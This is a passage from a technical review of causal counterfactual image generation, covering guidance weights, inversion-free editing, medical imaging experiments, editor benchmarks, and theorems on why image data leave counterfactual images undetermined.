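| Spatial, $\omega = 2$ | 99.1 | 0.171 | 0.211 |
| Semantic, no guidance | 93.3 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
| Semantic, $\omega = 2$ | 96.9 | 0.096 | 0.185 |

The semantic version changed the faces less at both settings but was slightly less reliable. However, guidance removed most of the semantic version's advantage in reversing the change. With no attributes changed, the two guided versions had the same reconstruction error, 0.130.

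A counterfactual image should stay close to the original, but it must also show the requested change. On a simpler version of the digit task, an earlier diffusion method by Sanchez and Tsaftaris produced images that were easier to reverse than those from any competing method. But a classifier found the requested digit in only 17 per cent of them, so most of the images had hardly changed.

For photographs with complicated backgrounds, Rasal and colleagues add *dynamic abduction*, which adjusts the empty token for each image at each step so the guided path stays close to the path the inversion followed. In their examples, this better preserved hairstyles, skin tone and backgrounds.

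Rasal and colleagues also applied semantic abduction to mammograms. Radiographers sometimes mark the skin with small triangles or circles, and classifiers can learn to associate these markers with cancer. The researchers trained on a dataset with 22,012 labelled images of markers and treated triangles, circles, breast density and cancer as separate causes of the image. Setting the markers to absent removed 95.2 per cent of the triangles and 91.7 per cent of the circles in the test images. This intervention has a plain physical meaning because the same woman could have had the scan without a marker.

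### Attribute amplification

Guidance multiplies the influence of every attribute, including those the intervention should not change. Suppose, at one pixel, the label "smiling" shifts the noise estimate by 0.2 and the label "male" shifts it by 0.1. A guidance weight of 3 increases these shifts to 0.6 and 0.3. An edit meant only to make a man smile then also makes him look more stereotypically male.

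Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call this *attribute amplification* in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. Earlier work had found it in hierarchical autoencoders after the second stage of training, so this remedy for ignored attributes could exaggerate the wrong ones.

Their solution divides the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the attribute that the intervention sets and its descendants, and the invariant group contains all the others. Each group has its own weight:

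$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega_{\text{aff}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{aff}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) + \omega_{\text{inv}}\,(\epsilon_{\text{inv}} - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the estimate without attributes, and $\epsilon_{\text{aff}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{inv}}$ are the estimates when the network receives only the corresponding group of attributes. With weights of 3 and 1.2, the two shifts in the example become 0.6 and 0.12. The method needs no retraining if each attribute already has a separate block in the network's input.

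Xia and colleagues tested it on 1,000 CelebA-HQ portraits with three attributes: smiling, male and young. The table shows the AUC for each attribute, in per cent, after they changed the smile.

| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Error after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| One weight of 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| Separate weights of 3 and 1.2 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

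With a single weight, the classifier could tell young faces from old ones much more easily than before, although the edit was meant to change only the smile. Separate weights produced the smile without this side effect, and the images were easier to reverse.

The AUC for the other attributes should stay the same, but Xia and colleagues count a lower value as better. When they changed age with the same pair of weights, the AUC for "male" fell from 95.7 to 90.0, which suggests that some faces had lost visible signs of their original sex. Reducing the larger weight to 2 limited the fall to 1.2 points but made the change in age less reliable. Age and sex are correlated in the dataset, and the mathematical justification for separate weights assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image.

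Xia and colleagues compared four methods of changing the recorded sex in 1,500 chest X-rays. All four raised the AUC for sex by 7.3 to 7.6 points. They also caused an unwanted rise in the average AUC for the other attributes, which was 9.0 points with the hierarchical autoencoder, 5.7 with a modified version of it, 10.7 with a single guidance weight, and only 0.6 with separate weights. For adding or removing an effusion, the unwanted rise was about 5 points with the first three methods and 0.6 with separate weights.

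The improvement requires more computation, since each step needs three noise estimates instead of two. It also depends on a causal graph that someone has to supply. If the graph omits an arrow from smiling to an open mouth, the method will keep the mouth closed when it adds a smile, just as it preserves the person's sex.

### Flows in a compressed space

Ordinary normalising flows are expensive for large images because every transformation works on the full set of pixels. Xing and colleagues' system, RadCF, first compresses an X-ray into a smaller array $z_0$ and then uses a flow to connect that array to noise $u$. During training the flow sees mixtures of the two,

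$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,u,$$

and learns the direction $u - z_0$ that leads from one to the other. Abduction follows the learned directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ under the old attributes, and rendering follows them back under the new ones. In principle the flow is exactly reversible, but the compression is not. A detail that the encoder discards, such as a thin line on the X-ray, cannot return in the counterfactual.

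Xing and colleagues compared RadCF with three other mechanisms on NIH-14, a public collection of chest X-rays. These included a flow that works directly on pixels and a diffusion model that uses spatial abduction. The table shows the results of changing the effusion status.

| Mechanism | Requested effusion status found | Original sex still found | LPIPS distance after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
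| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.246 |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.058 |
| Flow on pixels | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.034 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.039 |

The hierarchical autoencoder almost always produced the requested status, but in many cases it also changed the sex that a classifier predicted for the patient. The diffusion model usually preserved the patient but left out the effusion. RadCF fell between the two but still missed about a third of the requested changes. A generator can reproduce an X-ray well while making little use of the label, because an effusion may occupy only a small part of the image.

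RadCF was better at changing the view, which affects the whole image. It produced the requested view 99.6 per cent of the time, but a classifier detected the original effusion status in only 72.6 per cent of the images. Some of those mismatches may be classifier errors.

Hospitals often have too few labelled images to train such a model from scratch. Xing and colleagues therefore trained a model on one chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, and adapted it to another, NIH-14. With 5 per cent of the NIH-14 training images, the adapted model produced the requested view 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a model trained on those images alone.

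## Is the output of an image editor a counterfactual?

Most people who edit photographs use a large pretrained generator that follows written instructions, not one trained as part of a causal model. Its output can look just like a counterfactual image, but whether it is one depends on how the generator produced it. Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for at least three different things.

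### Three ways to make it rain

*Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, a later paper by Pan and Bareinboim, uses the example of a woman standing in a sunny garden. In its causal graph, the weather and the woman's age both affect whether she has an umbrella up. The weather does not affect her age or her pose, but in the training photographs young women appear more often in the rain.

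A causal counterfactual starts with $do(\text{weather} = \text{rain})$. The woman keeps her age and pose, and the umbrella opens with the probability the model gives for her.

A *classifier-flipping edit* starts with a program $c$ that labels photographs "sunny" or "rainy", and looks for the most similar image with the other label:

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i'\,:\,c(i') = \text{rainy}} d(i, i').$$

Finding the closest image that a classifier labels "rainy" has the same form as Chalupka and colleagues' manipulator function, with the classifier's label in place of the causal class. An open umbrella is good evidence of rain, so the closest "rainy" image may show a woman holding one under a blue sky. It may also look identical to the original to a person.

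Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, distinguish causal counterfactuals from classifier-flipping edits by the order of the steps. In a causal counterfactual, the researcher sets a factor and then sees how the classifier responds, whereas in a classifier-flipping edit, the researcher sets the classifier's response and then sees which factors changed. Some of those factors may have changed only because they make the real cause more likely, so the researcher can mistake them for the reason behind the classification. These edits can still show what a classifier is sensitive to, but not how changing one part of a scene would affect another, such as what rain would do to a garden.

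A *prompted edit* starts with a sentence such as "make it rain". The editor has learned from its training images what usually goes with such words. The edited image may show an open umbrella or no umbrella, or a woman in it may look younger because the rainy training photographs contained more young women.

| Kind of edit | What someone specifies | What decides whether the umbrella opens |
|---|---|---|
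| Causal counterfactual | A new value for the weather in a causal model | The umbrella's mechanism and the exogenous noise |
| Classifier-flipping edit | A new label from the classifier | Whether an umbrella is a small change that helps to flip the label |
| Prompted edit | An instruction in words | Patterns in the editor's training images |

A prompted edit can still happen to produce a correct counterfactual. Pan and Bareinboim work out what this requires, assuming that the image determines all the factors behind it, with or without labels. If $X$ is the changed factor, $D$ its descendants and $N$ everything else, then

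$$P(I_{x'} = i' \mid I = i) = [X(i') = x']\;[N(i') = N(i)]\;P(D_{x'} = D(i') \mid I = i),$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its content is true and 0 otherwise. The new picture must show rain, and everything that the weather doesn't affect must stay the same. The umbrella, the shadows and the wet ground must change with the probabilities that the causal model gives them.

Many image editors are designed only to make the requested change and preserve everything else. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) makes this a training objective and describes it as a fundamental causal principle that an intervention should alter only the intended attributes. If an editor applied this principle literally when adding rain to an image, a person's closed umbrella would stay closed, even though rain would usually cause the person to open it.

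### Abduction and inversion

Many editors first recover noise from which the generator would have produced the photograph, then run the generator again with a new prompt. This resembles abduction, but Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues separate the two in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*. Abduction infers the exogenous noise of a stated causal model. Inversion takes a generator $G$, an image $x$ and a condition $c$ such as a prompt, and returns any $z$ for which

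$$G(z, c) \approx x.$$

The two coincide for generators trained inside a causal model, like those in the previous section, but not for a *frozen* generator, which was trained for another purpose and whose parameters are kept fixed. Nobody has stated a causal model in which a frozen generator's $z$ is the exogenous noise, so $z$ is just an array from which the generator reproduces the picture.

Suppose two generators both set the brightness of one sky pixel to $0.7 + 0.1z$ on a sunny day, where $z$ is a standard normal random number. On a rainy day, one sets it to $0.4 + 0.1z$ and the other to $0.4 - 0.1z$. Both generators produce the same distribution of brightness for each kind of weather. If the pixel is 0.8 in a sunny photograph, inverting either generator gives $z = 1$, which reproduces the pixel exactly. Changing the weather to rain while keeping $z = 1$ gives 0.5 in the first generator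 and 0.3 in the second.

Perfect inversion therefore does not make the edited picture correct. Calling the generator a mechanism would not show which picture is correct either, but it would make the assumptions explicit. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that there is a condition for images that makes the counterfactual unique, but researchers have to impose it while training the generator and cannot add it afterwards.

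### Editing without inversion

Since inverting a frozen generator guarantees nothing, Vishnubhatla and colleagues tried leaving it out. They divide the task between a causal model that computes the new attributes and a *transport* that turns the old image into one with those attributes. For the transport they use FlowEdit, an existing editing method for flow models. Like the flow in RadCF, these models have a network $V$ that predicts the direction $\epsilon - x$ from an image $x$ to noise $\epsilon$. The method works as follows:

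1. Read the attributes $a$ from the image, infer the noise behind them, and run the intervention through the causal model to get the new attributes $a^*$.
2. Mix the original image with random noise: $z^{\text{src}} = (1 - t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$.
3. Shift this mixture by the change made so far: $z^{\text{tar}} = z_t + (z^{\text{src}} - x)$. Here $z_t$ is the partly edited image, which starts out equal to $x$.
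4. Run the network on $z^{\text{src}}$ with the old attributes and on $z^{\text{tar}}$ with the new ones.
5. Average the difference over several draws of the noise and move the image accordingly: $dz_t = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[V(z^{\text{tar}}, t, a^*) - V(z^{\text{src}}, t, a)\big]\,dt$.
6. Lower $t$ and repeat from step 2 until $t$ reaches 0.

Suppose the network's output for one pixel is 0.5 with the new attributes and 0.3 with the old ones. The output estimates noise minus image, so the higher output with the new attributes corresponds to a darker pixel. If the step lowers $t$ by 0.1, the pixel changes by $-0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = -0.02$, for example from 0.60 to 0.58.

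If the new attributes are the same as the old ones, the two outputs are equal at every step and the image does not change. Inversion does not guarantee this, because small errors add up over its many steps, both on the way to the noise and on the way back.

The new method uses abduction for the attributes but recovers no noise for the image. It keeps the picture recognisable by starting from the original and adding only differences. Nothing guarantees that the result is the right counterfactual, so Vishnubhatla and colleagues treat the choice between the two methods as an empirical question.

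### Larger changes or safer ones

Their main medical test used brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. They intervened on the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, by raising it to the 95th percentile. Both methods used the same trained network on the same 273 image slices from 91 people. The distances in the table are LPIPS distances from the original slice.

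| Measure | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance before any edit | 0.0508 | 0.0223 |
| Median distance after the edit | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| Distance after restoring the original volume | 0.4345 | 0.0470 |
| Unstable outputs | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion enlarged the ventricles much more but also changed the rest of the scan more. When a second edit restored the original ventricle volume, inversion's images ended up much farther from the originals than they usually were after the first edit, so the second edit seems to have added damage instead of undoing it. The inversion-free method almost returned to the original, which may be partly because its first edit was smaller. It produced less than half of the enlargement, so it would not serve a doctor well who wants to see how a patient's scan would look with much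 larger ventricles.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues also edited celebrity portraits from CelebA with a frozen copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. They used a classifier to check whether the requested attribute had appeared, and measured the results as an F1 score out of 100.

| Attribute changed | F1, inversion | F1, inversion-free | Distance, inversion | Distance, inversion-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
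| Young | 85.6 | 86.6 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 93.7 | 92.7 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 52.2 | 21.5 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 40.5 | 3.9 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and sex, the inversion-free method was about as effective and changed the pictures far less. It failed almost completely on baldness, where its distance was small only because it left the pictures nearly unchanged. The researchers suggest that bald people are rare in the generator's training images, so the generator responds weakly to the request. That can't be the whole explanation, because inversion scored 40.5 with the same generator.

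In a further test, they trained a smaller network from scratch on the labelled portraits and gave both methods the same amount of computation. The inversion-free method was now more effective on all four attributes, with an F1 score for baldness of 72.4, against 69.8 for inversion. But its bald portraits had an average distance of 0.430 from the originals, not far below the 0.517 for faces generated without using the original. The network often returned much the same face whoever was in the photograph, so those pictures show a bald man but not how the man in the photograph would look if he were bald.

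### Adding a causal graph to a pretrained generator

Large generators make realistic pictures, and training a new one is expensive, so several groups have tried to add causal structure to existing ones. *Causal-Adapter* first tested prompts alone with a frozen generator. Prompts could not specify fine differences in a continuous quantity such as ventricle volume, and editing one attribute of a face often changed others.

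Their system therefore takes a causal graph from the user and learns a mechanism for each attribute, $y_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i) + u_i$. The generator, Stable Diffusion, stays frozen, while a smaller network, the adapter, learns to steer it with the attributes. Each attribute also gets its own artificial word in the prompt, whose numerical representation changes with the attribute's value, and a training penalty keeps these words distinct. Editing follows the usual three steps, and the abduction step inverts the generator and adapter together.

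In Vishnubhatla and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, Causal-Adapter scored 49.7 on baldness, higher than either method with the frozen generator, but only 53.0 on age. Causal-Adapter used an older version of Stable Diffusion, so the difference may not come from the adapter alone.

The adapter's graph covers only labelled attributes, so if the photographs have no labels for umbrellas, it doesn't specify when one should open. Pan and Bareinboim designed their method for this situation. It uses a frozen Stable Diffusion model and a prompt describing the weather and any labelled factors that account for confounding, such as the woman's age. It inverts the generator to recover noise, then renders the picture again with a blend of the old and new prompts, searching for the best blend at each step.

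The search has to let the umbrella change while keeping the trees fixed, without labels for either, so it compares two edits. Editing the sunny photograph towards rain tends to add an umbrella, but it also alters the trees, because the generator doesn't keep these features separate. Editing a rainy version of the photograph towards sunshine alters the trees in the same way but adds no umbrella. Subtracting one edit from the other cancels the change to the trees and keeps the umbrella. Pan and Bareinboim prove the symmetry behind this cancellation only for a toy case in which every feature has two values.

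They first tested the theory, but not this search, on images of coloured digits. Each image had a bar whose width depended partly on the digit. Given the data and the graph, the probability of a thicker bar had to lie within a range about nine percentage points wide. Their model stayed within this range without any labels for bar width. An ordinary conditional diffusion model changed the colours, which it should have preserved, and Sauer and Geiger's generator left the bar width unchanged.

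In the garden photograph, the method added rain, opened an umbrella and softened the shadows. An editor based on inversion alone changed the woman and the scene, while one designed to preserve content left out the umbrella and kept the sharp shadows. The picture with the umbrella is more plausible, but we can't tell from a single picture whether the umbrella opens with the right probability. The method's guarantee also depends on the search preserving everything the weather doesn't affect, which the algorithm can't check directly.

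Xing and colleagues go further and alter the pretrained generator itself, which they call *specialisation*. If the generator normally takes text, they replace the text with recorded attributes, such as sex and effusion status, and train small adjustments to the generator's parameters. This turns the generator into an image mechanism, under the usual assumption of no confounding. They compared four ways of changing effusion status in 1,000 chest X-rays. RadEdit is a generator for X-rays, and SDXL is a general-purpose one.

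| Method | Requested effusion status found | Original sex still found | LPIPS distance after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL with a text prompt | 77.6% | 68.0% | 0.488 |
| RadEdit with a mask marking the area to edit | 56.6% | 97.2% | 0.107 |
| Causal-Adapter on RadEdit | 53.1% | 97.4% | 0.223 |
| Specialised RadEdit | 68.2% | 97.6% | 0.174 |

The text prompt produced the requested status most often, but in about a third of the images a classifier no longer found the patient's original sex. The specialised generator produced the requested status less often but preserved the patient much better. When the researchers changed the recorded sex, it produced the requested sex in 54.7 per cent of the images, compared with 16.0 per cent for Causal-Adapter.

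Xing and colleagues then used counterfactual X-rays from their own system to examine classifiers, in the order that Parafita and Vitrià recommend. They trained ten classifiers to detect effusions, using data in which the view of the chest was increasingly correlated with effusions. Changing only the view altered 11 per cent of predictions when the training data had no such bias and 47 per cent when the bias was strongest. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, since all ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images.

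### Do leading editors carry through the consequences?

Researchers can check whether a commercial editor's pictures include the consequences of a requested change, even without knowing how the editor works. *PICABench* (2025) tests physical effects, such as whether removing an object also removes its shadow and reflection. *KRIS-Bench* (2025) has more than 1,200 cases that require factual, conceptual or procedural knowledge. *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025) introduced RISEBench, whose causal cases involve outside forces or events that change an object. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) covers five kinds of reasoning, including causal consistency.

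The newest large test is an expanded RISEBench with 1,000 cases, 200 of them causal. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 58 editors and editing systems on it. An editor solves a case only if it gets full marks for following the instruction, preserving what should stay the same, and making the change look plausible.

| Editor | Causal cases solved | All cases solved |
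|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 69.0% | 56.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 71.0% | 54.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 67.0% | 50.8% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct (best open model) | 37.5% | 23.0% |

The leading editors did better on common-sense causal cases than on cases that depended on details of the image. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 78.8 per cent of the common-sense cases, but only 55.0 per cent of those where it had to infer from the image what to change and by how much.

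Two of Google's Gemini models gave the scores. On a sample of 200 edited images, the chosen judge's scores for following the instruction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of four human judges, but only 0.41 for plausibility. The scores for OpenAI's model are also one version out of date, because the company released GPT-Image-2.6 a few weeks later (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

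The best PICABench scores reported in *From Statics to Dynamics* (2026) were 67.05 out of 100 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 66.16 for Nano Banana Pro. Both editors scored below 59 on the causality part. These results date from February 2026, and OpenAI has since released several newer editors.

Yang and colleagues also have a category named "counterfactual", in which GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 72.0 per cent of the cases. The word has yet another meaning here, since the editor must either correct something impossible in a picture or show a world in which a familiar rule no longer holds. *PhyEditBench* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes 35 "anti-physics" cases. Such cases break the mechanisms that a causal counterfactual would keep, so a high score on them is little evidence of how an editor would handle the umbrella example.

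Most of the causal cases also differ from counterfactuals in the moment they show. Guo and colleagues took 238 cases from real videos and compared each edited picture with what the camera recorded after an event, such as an object falling or breaking. An editor that does well can predict what happens next, whereas a counterfactual image shows the same moment under different circumstances. In the garden example, the test would be whether the woman would already have had her umbrella up, rather than whether she opens it once the rain starts.

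Much of the difficulty seems to lie in working out the consequences rather than drawing them. Yang and colleagues found that FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a small open editor, solved 16.5 per cent of the causal cases by itself. When a language model first worked out the resulting scene and rewrote the instruction, the same editor solved 50.5 per cent. The language model informally determines what should change before the image is generated, as the causal model does in Vishnubhatla and colleagues' method.

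An editor that predicts consequences well should also be consistent about amounts. If no water drains away, an hour of light rain should leave the same puddles as half an hour of rain twice as heavy. *Equal Dose, Different Coverage* (2026) tests whether editors produce equal changes in the picture for processes with the same rate times duration.

*DOMINO* (2026) makes the planning stage more explicit. Before DOMINO edits a picture, its language model writes a graph of the scene and the edit's expected consequences. Another call to the same model then checks that the plan acts on the right object and doesn't preserve anything that ought to change. People can read and dispute this graph, which they can't do with an ordinary prompted edit. But because the same model writes and checks the plan, an error about the effects of rain, for example, could pass both stages.

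## Do image data determine what the counterfactual image looks like?

Image data generally do not determine what the counterfactual image looks like, however many photographs someone collects. Pan and Bareinboim proved that labelled images alone almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images, and that adding the correct causal graph does not determine it either. A better generator would not help, because the photographs do not contain the information needed.

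### Three models of one young man

The *image causal hierarchy theorem* applies when the only available data are labelled images. For almost every causal model of the factors and the image, another model produces exactly the same labelled images but different counterfactual images. "Almost every" again means the exceptions have measure zero.

The proof starts from Bareinboim and colleagues' result that data from one level of the causal hierarchy don't determine the answers to some higher-level questions. Two models of the factors, such as age and hair colour, can therefore fit the same labels but give different answers to a counterfactual question. Pan and Bareinboim attach the same image mechanism to both models, so both also produce the same photographs. Because the labels are visible in an image, models that predict different rates of hair turning grey also produce different counterfactual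 images.

In their face model, the task is to take a young man without grey hair and make him old, which changes $Y$ from 1 to 0. In the data, 40 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people have grey hair. At least three models fit these data.

In the original model, he turns grey with probability 0.4, because his current hair colour does not help predict his hair colour in old age.

A *generation model* makes hair depend on $U_Y$, the noise behind age, instead of on age itself:

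$$H := \begin{cases} U_{H_1} & \text{if } U_Y = 0 \\ U_{H_2} & \text{if } U_Y = 1. \end{cases}$$

In the photographs $Y$ always equals $U_Y$, so the data are the same. But an intervention changes $Y$ and leaves $U_Y$ alone, so making this man old never turns his hair grey. It is as if hair colour depended on year of birth rather than age. Photographs taken in a single year cannot show which one matters, because year of birth then determines age.

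In a *lasting-grey model*, some people are grey at any age and others turn grey only when old:

$$H := \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } U_{H_2} = 1, \text{ or if } Y = 0 \text{ and } U_{H_1} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The probability that $U_{H_1} = 1$ is now 0.25 instead of 0.4. Among the young, 20 per cent are grey. Among the old, the same 20 per cent and a quarter of the remaining 80 per cent are grey, which makes 40 per cent in total. The man is not grey now, so he belongs to the 80 per cent and would be grey when old with probability 0.25.

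### What the causal graph adds

The causal graph rules out the generation model because it has an arrow from age to hair and no confounding between them. In the generation model, they share a hidden common cause, $U_Y$. Both of the other models are consistent with the graph, so the graph does not determine whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.25.

The graph does limit the answer, though. Sort people into four types by what their hair would look like at each age: grey at both, grey only if old, grey only if young, and grey at neither. Let $b$ be the share who would be grey at both ages and $o$ the share who would be grey only if old. Because nothing confounds age and hair, the old people in the data are a fair sample of how everyone would look when old, so

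$$b + o = 0.4.$$

In the same way, $b$ plus the share who would be grey only if young is 0.2. So $b$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and $o$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The man belongs to the 80 per cent who would not be grey when young, so his probability of being grey when old is $o/0.8$, which is between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Type of person | Lasting-grey model | Original model | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
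| Grey at both ages | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Grey only if old | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Grey only if young | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Grey at neither age | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Probability that the man turns grey | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Pan and Bareinboim call the two ends of such a range the *optimal counterfactual bounds*. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{young}}$ are the shares of grey-haired people among the old and the young, the bounds are

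$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_{\text{old}} - g_{\text{young}}}{1 - g_{\text{young}}}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{g_{\text{old}}}{1 - g_{\text{young}}}\right).$$

If the graph allowed confounding between age and hair, the range would be 0 to 1, because we could not infer from old people's hair how young people's hair would look in old age. Without confounding, a randomised experiment would not narrow the range, because it would give the same 40 and 20 per cent.

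Some values in the range have odd implications. At the upper end, every grey-haired young person would lose their grey hair on becoming old, and in the original model 60 per cent would. If we assume that ageing never removes grey hair, the only possible value is 0.25.

The same problem arises without images. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which calculates ranges to judge whether decisions treat people fairly, notes that the data and the true causal graph together usually don't determine counterfactual probabilities.

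The range can be very narrow for real photographs. For a young man without grey hair in CelebA-HQ, Pan and Bareinboim calculate a probability between 0.179 and 0.181. When neither bound is cut off at 0 or 1, the width of the range is $g_{\text{young}}/(1 - g_{\text{young}})$, so a width of 0.002 means that only about 0.2 per cent of the young people have grey hair. The models must then all give nearly the same probability. But people labelled these faces by eye, and they may have been less willing to call someone with grey hair young. Hair colour would then affect the age label, contrary to the graph, and the narrow range would be misleading.

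### Features without labels

Hair colour is labelled in this example, but most features in a photograph are not. Pan and Bareinboim use unlabelled features to prove that the correct causal graph is not enough to determine the counterfactual image, and they use smiles as an example.

Let $S = 1$ mean that a person is smiling, and let $U_S$ be a fair coin that is independent of everything else. Consider two mechanisms for the smile:

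$$S := U_S \qquad \text{or} \qquad S := U_S \oplus Y.$$

With either mechanism, half of the young people and half of the old people smile, so the photographs are the same. With $S := U_S$, making a person older leaves the smile alone. With $S := U_S \oplus Y$, it always reverses the smile. A serious young man therefore becomes a serious old man in one model and a smiling old man in the other. (The paper's printed conclusion calls the probabilities of the smiling picture "the same" in the two models, but the argument requires them to be different.)

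The graph permits both mechanisms because its arrow from age to the image allows age to affect unlabelled features in any way. We know from experience with people, not from the data or the graph, that growing older doesn't reverse their smiles. For a less familiar feature, such as a faint texture in a brain scan, we may have no such knowledge.

Labelling the smiles would not be enough to keep the serious young man serious when old. Someone would also have to remove the graph's arrow from age to smiling. If the arrow stayed, the formula for hair would give a lower bound of $(0.5 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0$ and an upper bound of $0.5/0.5 = 1$, because half of each age group smiles. He could then have any probability of smiling when old.

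The general proof does not need a fair coin. Suppose one group of people would smile at either age, and an equally large group would smile at neither. If we swap what the two groups would do when old and keep what they do when young, the share of smiling old people does not change, and neither do the photographs. But everyone in the two groups now has the opposite counterfactual expression. The swap works for any unlabelled feature that is visible in the image, as long as some people of each age have it and others do not. Pan and Bareinboim assume that images contain at least one unlabelled feature that anyone could see in the picture, which is hard to dispute.

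*Causal-Adapter* tests whether reversing an edit restores the original image and uses this as practical evidence about its counterfactual images, but states that "exact theoretical identifiability remains an open challenge". A perfect score on this test would not show which of the two smile models was right, because in both models, making the man young again restores his original expression exactly.

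### Accepting any answer within the range

Since the exact answer is out of reach, Pan and Bareinboim ask for less. The user names the labelled features that matter, which they call the *care set*. A generator is then a *counterfactually consistent estimator* if it meets two conditions:

1. It reproduces the distribution of the labelled images.
2. For the features in the care set, its counterfactual probabilities lie within the optimal bounds.

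If the care set contains only age and gender, the young man must remain a man with probability 1, because age does not affect gender in the graph, but his hair can be any colour. If the care set also includes hair colour, his hair must turn grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that any generator meets both conditions if it reproduces the labelled images and obeys the correct graph. The proof is short because the bounds are by definition the lowest and highest values that such models can give. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumptions, but it does let engineers connect a set of neural networks according to the graph and train them on the labelled images without calculating the bounds first. The guarantee holds exactly only if the networks reproduce the data exactly, which trained networks never quite do.

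The standard leaves much about the counterfactual image undetermined. It accepts 0.25 and 0.5 equally, although the true value in the example is 0.4. It applies to frequencies over many edits, so it can't be used to judge a single picture of the man with grey hair. It also places no limits on unlabelled features. A generator could replace the man with a different old man in a different room, which few people would accept as a picture of him, and still be counterfactually consistent as long as it kept the gender and produced grey hair often enough.

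*Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* extends the guarantee to some unlabeled features. Anything the intervention does not affect must stay the same, and the probability that a directly affected feature changes must fall within its bounds. In the garden photograph, the guarantee covers the umbrella, which depends only on the weather and the woman's age. It would not cover whether her hair gets wet, because that depends on the umbrella, which the weather also affects.

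### Digits and faces

Pan and Bareinboim tested their generator on coloured digits, some of which had a blue bar across the top. They wrote the causal models for these images, so they knew the correct answers as well as the bounds. In one model, the digit and its colour share a hidden cause, and both affect whether there is a bar. In the other, the digit affects the colour, the colour affects whether there is a bar, and the digit and the bar share a hidden cause.

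They compared their generator with three others: an autoencoder that conditions on the edited feature, Sauer and Geiger's generator, and DEAR, which uses a causal graph but assumes no confounding.

| Original and edit | Result in question | Probability allowed | Other generators within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 with a bar, changed to a 6 | Red 6 without a bar | 0.66 to 1 | None |
| Green 1 with a bar, bar removed | Green 1 without a bar | 1 | Sauer and Geiger's |
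| Green 7 with a bar, changed to a 2 | Green 2 without a bar | 0 | Sauer and Geiger's |
| Red 4 without a bar, changed to green | Green 4 with a bar | 0.12 to 1 | DEAR, roughly |

Pan and Bareinboim's generator stayed within the bounds in all four cases. Sauer and Geiger's generator changes only the requested feature, so it was right about the green 1, where nothing else should change. It also never produced a green 2 without a bar, but only because it left out every effect of the digit. The red 4 is a weak test, since almost any probability would pass. DEAR came close to passing it, even though it often changed the digit, which should have stayed the same.

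The graph also rules out some results that look plausible. In the green 7 example, the digit can affect the bar only by changing the colour. If the new 2 is still green, the bar has to stay, even though green 2s without bars are common in the data.

For faces from CelebA-HQ, Pan and Bareinboim relied mainly on example pictures. They assumed that smiling tends to open the mouth and not the reverse, so opening a person's mouth should not add a smile, but the autoencoder added one. They also made people older. In CelebA-HQ, 71 per cent of the young people are women and 66 per cent of the old people are men, and both the autoencoder and DEAR changed some people's gender along with their age. Pan and Bareinboim's generator preserved gender but did not guarantee that the background would stay the same.

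Example pictures can show that an edit changed a person's gender when it shouldn't have, but they can't show whether grey hair appears at the right rate. Checking that a generator produces grey hair at a rate between 0.179 and 0.181 would take well over 100,000 edited faces.

### Generating several answers

A generator that meets Pan and Bareinboim's standard gives one answer from the range without showing how different the others could be. Training it again may not reveal the other answers either. Chen and colleagues trained one such generator five times, from different random starting points, on images of 0s and 1s with green or blue backgrounds and a hidden confounder. After an intervention that made every digit a 1, about 62 per cent of the backgrounds were blue, and the runs differed by only about 2 percentage points, although any share from 42 to 88 per cent was consistent with the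 data. Agreement between runs may only mean that training tends to find the same model.

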